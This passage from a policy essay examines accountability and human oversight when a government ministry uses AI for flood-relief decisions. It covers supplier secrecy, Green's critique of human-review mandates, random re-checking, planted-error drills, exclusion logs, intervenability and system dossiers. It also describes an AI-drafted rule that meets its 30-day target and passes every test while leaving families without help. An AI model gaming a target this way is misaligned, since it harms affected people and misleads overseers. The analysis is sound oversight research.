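Secrecy can protect a supplier even without a cap on liability, because the ministry may not be able to prove what went wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that developers avoid sharing technical details to prevent industrial espionage and keep their customers. They cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, in which private contractors could not or would not explain failures in the systems that some American states used to allocate welfare benefits. A ministry that wants to be able to answer to parliament therefore has to secure access for investigators before it signs the contract, while it can still choose another supplier.

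Sometimes it isn't clear whether a government has bought an AI tool. According to Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, representatives of the UK's science and technology department describe its partnerships with AI vendors as "collaborations" rather than procurement, because the department intends to scale tools up, not use them off the shelf. The government has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Such memoranda usually state shared intentions and create few legally enforceable duties, so they are unlikely to settle who pays when a tool fails.

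Under the committee's principle, the developer isn't always responsible. The company that built the language model behind the asylum tools can test how often the model omits facts from a long document, and one correction would help every customer. But the company doesn't know how much time the Home Office gives its caseworkers. A ministry can also refuse bad terms more easily than a small charity or a parish council can.

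### Signatory, institution or developer

The case for holding the person who signs a decision responsible is that everyone knows in advance who she is. She has a reason to read the decision before signing it, and a family affected by it can name her in a complaint. This works well if she can refuse to sign without suffering for it. If she can't, holding her responsible mostly protects the people above her.

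An institution can still be held responsible after its staff resign or retire. Eight of the 12 public servants who breached the code of conduct over Robodebt had left by the time of the findings, but the Australian government was still there to pay. It had also controlled the staffing, the deadlines and the choice of software. But when the institution is held responsible, no particular person has to bear the loss, because the compensation comes out of public money, often after the people in charge have moved on. Paying the victims from the ministry's own budget might help a little, though that could leave less money for the next flood.

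Making the developer liable encourages the people who understand the software best to look for defects and disclose them. Liability is most justified when the developer knew of a weakness, hid it, or promised more than the system could do. It is much harder to justify when the software worked as described and the government used it to apply a bad rule.

These three kinds of responsibility can coexist because they cover different things. The relief official can answer for a measurement she could have read, the ministry for the pace of work and the families' money, and the contractor for a defect it kept quiet about. But the contractor and the official are poor candidates for blame over the photograph rule, because the ministers chose the 30-day target and could have asked how many flooded families would get nothing.

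## Keeping officials in control and what it costs

Many governments require officials to review AI recommendations without checking that the officials can catch errors. Green (2021) examined 41 policies from around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that a person may depart from the software's advice, and ten of those concern American tools that score defendants or families for risk. Only seven call for "meaningful" human input, without defining it.

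According to Green, most research suggests that people can't reliably do the checking these policies expect. Green also argues that the policies make flawed systems look safe, so agencies adopt the systems and later blame front-line staff. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man on a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators and denied that the technology had failed, even though the chief also said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

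Green finds a similar evasion in a Wisconsin court ruling on risk scores in sentencing. The court accepted the use of a score partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. But if a score never changes a sentence, judges have no reason to see it. A ministry that calls its AI "only advisory" should be able to say which decisions it expects the advice to change.

The first criticism doesn't rule out using AI to help officials, since people with AI usually do better than people alone. Green also cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of a risk tool's errors. The second criticism is harder to answer, because even perfect reviewers would enforce a bad rule, such as the one that made photographs compulsory.

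### Testing review before relying on it

Green would make agencies justify a system before they use it. The relief ministry would first rule out any use that would be wrong even if the software were accurate. It would then ask how much discretion the decision needs and how far anyone can trust the system. Deciding whether water rose above floor level takes little discretion, so a well-tested system could do most of the checking. People should decide claims of hardship, with AI involved only if research shows that it helps.

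If officials and software will work together, the ministry would test the combination, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with practitioners. It would publish the results and need approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need city council approval before using surveillance technology.

A trial in which 30 officials each decided 100 closed files at five minutes a file would take 250 hours of officials' time, plus the time to establish the right answers. The ministry would have to hold the trial and the public debate before a flood, because families can't wait for them afterwards.

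*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with empirical tests as ways to assess human oversight. Checklists are cheaper. After officials take a half-hour course, an auditor could tick a box saying they know about their tendency to overtrust software. An empirical test would show whether they detect and correct wrong outputs, but tests need specialist staff, the results may not carry over to another office, and nobody has settled how often to repeat them. Langer and colleagues suggest adding a test when the checklist leaves doubt.

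A trial in a system's first week could make human review look better than it will be after a year. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which people came to rely on tools that gave direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors.

### Finding what the system left out

An independent brief can reveal what a summary or a short list of options leaves out. Before the minister signs the flood rule, three officials who haven't seen the AI's draft could write a brief based on the relief act and visits to the flooded streets. If the three of them spent two weeks on it, that would take 240 hours of staff time. That is reasonable for a rule that governs 100 million in payments, but no ministry could do it for every file.

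A second AI system would be much cheaper. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93, so a second system can find mistakes that the first one misses. But the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Seven is a small number, and Litvak didn't count false alarms, but the result suggests using a second AI system to find mistakes and a person with outside knowledge to find gaps.

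The ministry could also record each rule that officials or the system drafted and then dropped, with the reason. Recording 20 dropped rules at 15 minutes each would take five hours. A parliamentary committee could then ask why the ministers rejected a rule without the photograph requirement. The list can't include rules that were never drafted. Software can also fill it with trivial variants, so an official would have to decide which rules differ in substance. There is little direct evidence on whether such lists change decisions.

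Niu proposes a similar record for documents as the first of four remedies for the loss of control described in *The Chancellor Trap*. For each important output, the system would list the material the AI model received, the documents a search found but ranked too low to include, and the passages it cut for length. It would also give a standard reason for each exclusion. An auditor could then discover, for example, that the system usually cuts surveyors' handwritten notes.

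Niu cites tests in which leading legal research tools produced false material in roughly 17 to 33 per cent of cases. This is a good reason to check sources, but it doesn't show that exclusion logs reduce errors. The logs can also miss omissions. If the model receives the surveyor's report but leaves the measurement out of its summary, the log will still list the report as included. Logs are easy to produce, but somebody has to read them, and at ten minutes each, 50 logs take just over eight hours.

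### The work of saying no

Niu's second remedy is to make approval harder when the stakes are high. The software would impose a delay, and the official would have to ask for more evidence, inspect the sources or write down why she approves. Spending two minutes on the surveyor's report for each of 2,000 recommended refusals would take her about 67 hours.

The delay alone probably does little. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that people still tend to miss rare targets in visual searches when they are made to wait before answering. Looking at the surveyor's report at least gives the official a fact that could change her mind.

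A ministry can also make accepting and rejecting a recommendation take the same amount of work. The official in the earlier example could reject only six of her 100 daily files because each rejection took so long. If accepting and rejecting both took just under five minutes, she could finish all 100 files in eight hours and reject every recommendation she thought was wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overriding the software should not harm an official's career when managers also measure speed.

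However, some agencies have a reason to make overrides harder. Green reports that American judges often override recommendations to release defendants, and that they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Making overrides easier could produce more decisions like these. A better rule might depend on the consequence for the family, with the official writing reasons for every refusal, whether or not the AI recommended it. This would add little work where the law already requires reasons, though she might paste in the AI's reasons instead of writing her own.

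A mandatory critique, another of Niu's remedies, could help with that. The official would see the case against each recommendation and record how she resolved the disagreement, so dissent wouldn't depend on one brave colleague. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which reasons against an AI's answer reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. AI could write the critique cheaply for single files, but for the flood rule, an official from the ministry that stands to lose money would probably write a better one.

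### Re-deciding 500 cases

Suppose officials at the relief ministry re-decide a random 5 per cent of its 10,000 cases from the full file, without seeing the earlier results. If each case takes 40 minutes, the 500 cases take about 333 hours. Ten officials could finish in a little over four days. If an hour of their time costs 50, the exercise costs about 16,700, roughly what the scheme pays two families.

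*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for what this money buys. The cost of random checking is

C = cθ(1 − θ) / τ²

where c is the cost of one human check, θ is the true error rate, and τ is the standard error, a measure of how far the estimate is likely to be off. The formula implies that with a true error rate of 5 per cent, 500 cases give a standard error of about one percentage point. The estimate will usually fall between 3 and 7 per cent. The ministry would probably notice if errors doubled from one year to the next, but not if they rose from 5 to 6 per cent. Halving the standard error would take 2,000 cases and 1,333 hours.

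If a fifth of all decisions are refusals, the 500 cases will include only about 100 of them. Because a wrongful refusal can do the most harm, the ministry might sample 250 refusals and 250 payments, then weight the results to estimate the overall error rate.

Forty minutes may be too low an estimate. American states already re-check a random sample of cases in SNAP, the federal food benefit programme. A 2026 notice in the Federal Register estimates that they will complete 46,418 reviews a year. The US agriculture department estimates on the review form that each response takes an average of 8.9 hours, including the time to gather data. At that rate, the 500 flood cases would take 4,450 hours. A flood claim is probably simpler to check than a household's income, but a reviewer who visits the house will need much more than 40 minutes.

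SNAP shows that governments can keep up random checks on a large scale. Its estimate covers active cases, but a flood audit would also have to include the families that officials refused. The audit would find departures from the rule but not faults in the rule itself.

### Planting errors

Random checks show how many errors remain. A ministry can also plant errors to learn how many its reviewers catch. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Software adds pictures of weapons to some X-ray images of bags, and managers use the results to identify screeners who miss too many. Many countries require these tests.

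Planting errors may also make people better at finding real ones. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10 per cent of the ordinary trials. When they added 50 trials with feedback and more frequent targets, the students found more of the rare targets in the ordinary trials, with few false alarms. The students also took about 8 per cent longer to decide correctly that there was no T. But in a further experiment, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. A ministry that plants only wrong numbers may therefore teach its officials to look for wrong numbers, so it should also plant summaries that leave out a decisive fact.

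*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI's suggestion was right, but only 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, argue that organisations should routinely test whether staff recognise mistakes in AI advice. AI companies may not be doing much better than ministries. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring how many planted flaws get past both the companies' automated monitors and their staff, and notes that nobody has published a comparable test of the staff.

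In the flood scheme, writing 100 false files at half an hour each would take 50 hours, and officials would spend about eight more hours reading them. The ministry would have to remove the false files before any money or letters went out. If officials caught 30 of the 100, the true catch rate would probably be between 21 and 39 per cent, which is precise enough to judge an office. But if ten officials saw ten planted errors each, their individual results would be too uncertain to justify disciplining anyone.

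### Stepping in without switching off

A reviewer who finds a problem needs a practical way to act on it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes a middle course between letting a system run and stopping it. Under intervenability, people can temporarily change what the system does, and it then resumes its normal work. A temporary override that ends by itself would help truck drivers who switch off an automatic brake assistant near a motorway entrance because it reacts to merging cars, then forget to turn it back on.

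Herrmann ranks interventions by the mental effort they take. In the flood scheme, the six levels could be:

1. Hold one decision until a surveyor has visited.
2. Change the decision on that case.
3. Change a threshold for that case.
4. Try out different thresholds to see what happens.
5. Change how the system treats a type of case for a while, such as homes near a broken river gauge.
6. Intervene in several linked decisions and watch for side effects.

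Most interventions in single cases are at the lower levels. A minister who raises the budget for farms is intervening at the sixth level, because homes or shops will lose money. Herrmann derived the levels from a theory of how people plan their actions and did not test them. An official who makes exceptions for one family but not its neighbours may also be acting unfairly. If officials keep making the same correction, the ministry should change the system permanently.

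Expiry dates can force a decision about whether to continue. Permission to use the system, and the rule it drafted, could lapse after a year unless the minister renews them after reading an audit. This helps prevent drift through small amendments. A 40-hour review each year would cost little, but the minister could begin to sign renewals as a matter of routine. A lapse must not stop payments to families, so an earlier rule should apply until the minister decides.

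A ministry also needs drills in working without the system. Once a year, officials could decide 100 closed files without it, which would take about 67 hours at 40 minutes each. A team of five could also spend two weeks writing a relief rule for an old flood, which would take 400 hours. The ministry would learn how long the work takes without the system, and newer staff would practise work they might otherwise never do. All three ministries would have to take part in drills for the shared flood plan, since coordinating with one another may be the hardest skill to recover.

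### A file on the system itself

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes adding a "Model and System Dossier" to the record that American agencies already keep of their decisions. The dossier would cover the system's purpose, data, tests, monitoring and changes, name the officials responsible, and list any limits the supplier places on disclosure. It would also state whether reviewers use their discretion in practice.

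An agency would have to give notice when an update materially changed the results or the reasoning. If a new version of the flood system raised refusals from 20 to 26 per cent, the ministry could not treat it as routine maintenance. Courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had followed a proper audit regime with independent verification, but challengers could still win by finding a specific flaw.

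Caputo expects this to reduce the overall burden, because one evaluation can serve many decisions, but it takes a lot of work at first. American agencies reported 445 high-impact uses of AI in their 2025 inventory. If the dossier for each use took 400 hours, the agencies would need 178,000 hours, or about 89 people working for a year. Caputo also warns about the burden of piling up procedures. A recent revision that changed a single number in an American air pollution standard took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page preamble.

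The audits need independent auditors. Niu's remaining remedy is a safety unit that can block a release and doesn't answer to the team responsible for speed. In the flood scheme, this unit could delay the photograph amendment until someone counted the families it would exclude. Caputo would combine auditors inside each agency with outside government auditors and central review of the riskiest systems.

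If an official never overrides the software, Caputo suggests treating that as evidence that the review isn't meaningful. But a low override rate is ambiguous, and approving files faster than anyone could read them is much better evidence. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends checking the quality of overrides and whether reviewers could change outcomes.

The dossier is better suited to recommendations on individual families than to the flood rule. For the rule, it could accurately record that the system had optimised its 30-day target and passed every test. Caputo's separate idea of an AI tool for legislators would help more with the rule, because legislators could use it to ask which alternatives an agency had considered and how its conclusions would change under other assumptions.

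### When reviewing every case makes things worse

All these arrangements take up time that officials could spend paying families. If the system is accurate and people agree on the aim, reviewing every case can be a poor use of that time. In the earlier example, when the system was wrong on 1 per cent of files, the reviewer raised the error rate to 1.69 per cent. At five minutes per file, reviewing 10,000 files would take the ministry 833 hours and result in 69 more errors.

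Green accepts much of this. When a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, he recommends leaving it mainly or solely to the algorithm, and says too much human involvement could make the decision worse. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), Engin, Gordon and colleagues add that a government also fails the public if it declines to use a system that would materially improve outcomes. *READY or Not* (2026) treats supervision as a limited resource and reports its burden alongside a system's reliability and running costs.

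People can then control the aims, the rule and the audits instead of each file. This argument works well for water depth, provided that somebody has measured the system's accuracy on current forms. It is weaker for hardship, where officials may reasonably disagree about the right answer. Audits also come too late for a family that has already lost its home, so the ministry would still need to offer a quick appeal to a person.

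A compromise is to send officials only the difficult cases. But *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight then depends on which outputs reach them. If the system refers only the cases it is least confident about, officials will never see the mistakes it makes with high confidence. Adding a random sample of the other cases to their queue would let them see some of these mistakes.

### Matching the arrangement to the role

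*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of oversight: of single decisions as they happen, of the whole system, and of compliance. When AI has the preparatory role, a ministry can use all three because it has thousands of decisions to compare. When AI has the central role and drafts a rule, the ministry has only one decision to examine. The hours below are illustrative figures for the time oversight takes in the flood scheme.

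| Arrangement | Hours | Preparatory role | Central role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent brief | 240 | Only for rare, grave cases | Very useful, if the authors haven't seen the AI's draft |
| Record of discarded options | 5 | Little use when the choice is pay or refuse | Useful, and cheap |
| Reading 50 exclusion logs | 8 | Useful for finding patterns | Useful if the logs cover all three ministries |
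| Re-deciding 500 cases | 333 | The best measure of remaining errors | Tests how officials apply the rule, not the rule |
| 100 planted errors | 58 | The best measure of what reviewers catch | Possible in a draft rule, but too few cases to count |
| Yearly renewal | 40 | Useful after software updates | Very useful, because small amendments add up |
| Drill without the system | 67 for files, 400 for a rule | Cheap | Expensive, but it shows whether withdrawal is realistic |

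For the central role, the scarcest resource is the ministers' time. Before the system drafts anything, the three flood ministers could meet for two hours to choose the target themselves, using an estimate of how many flooded households each version would leave without help. The meeting would take six hours of ministers' time in total, and they would consider the 1,200 families before anyone wrote the photograph rule.
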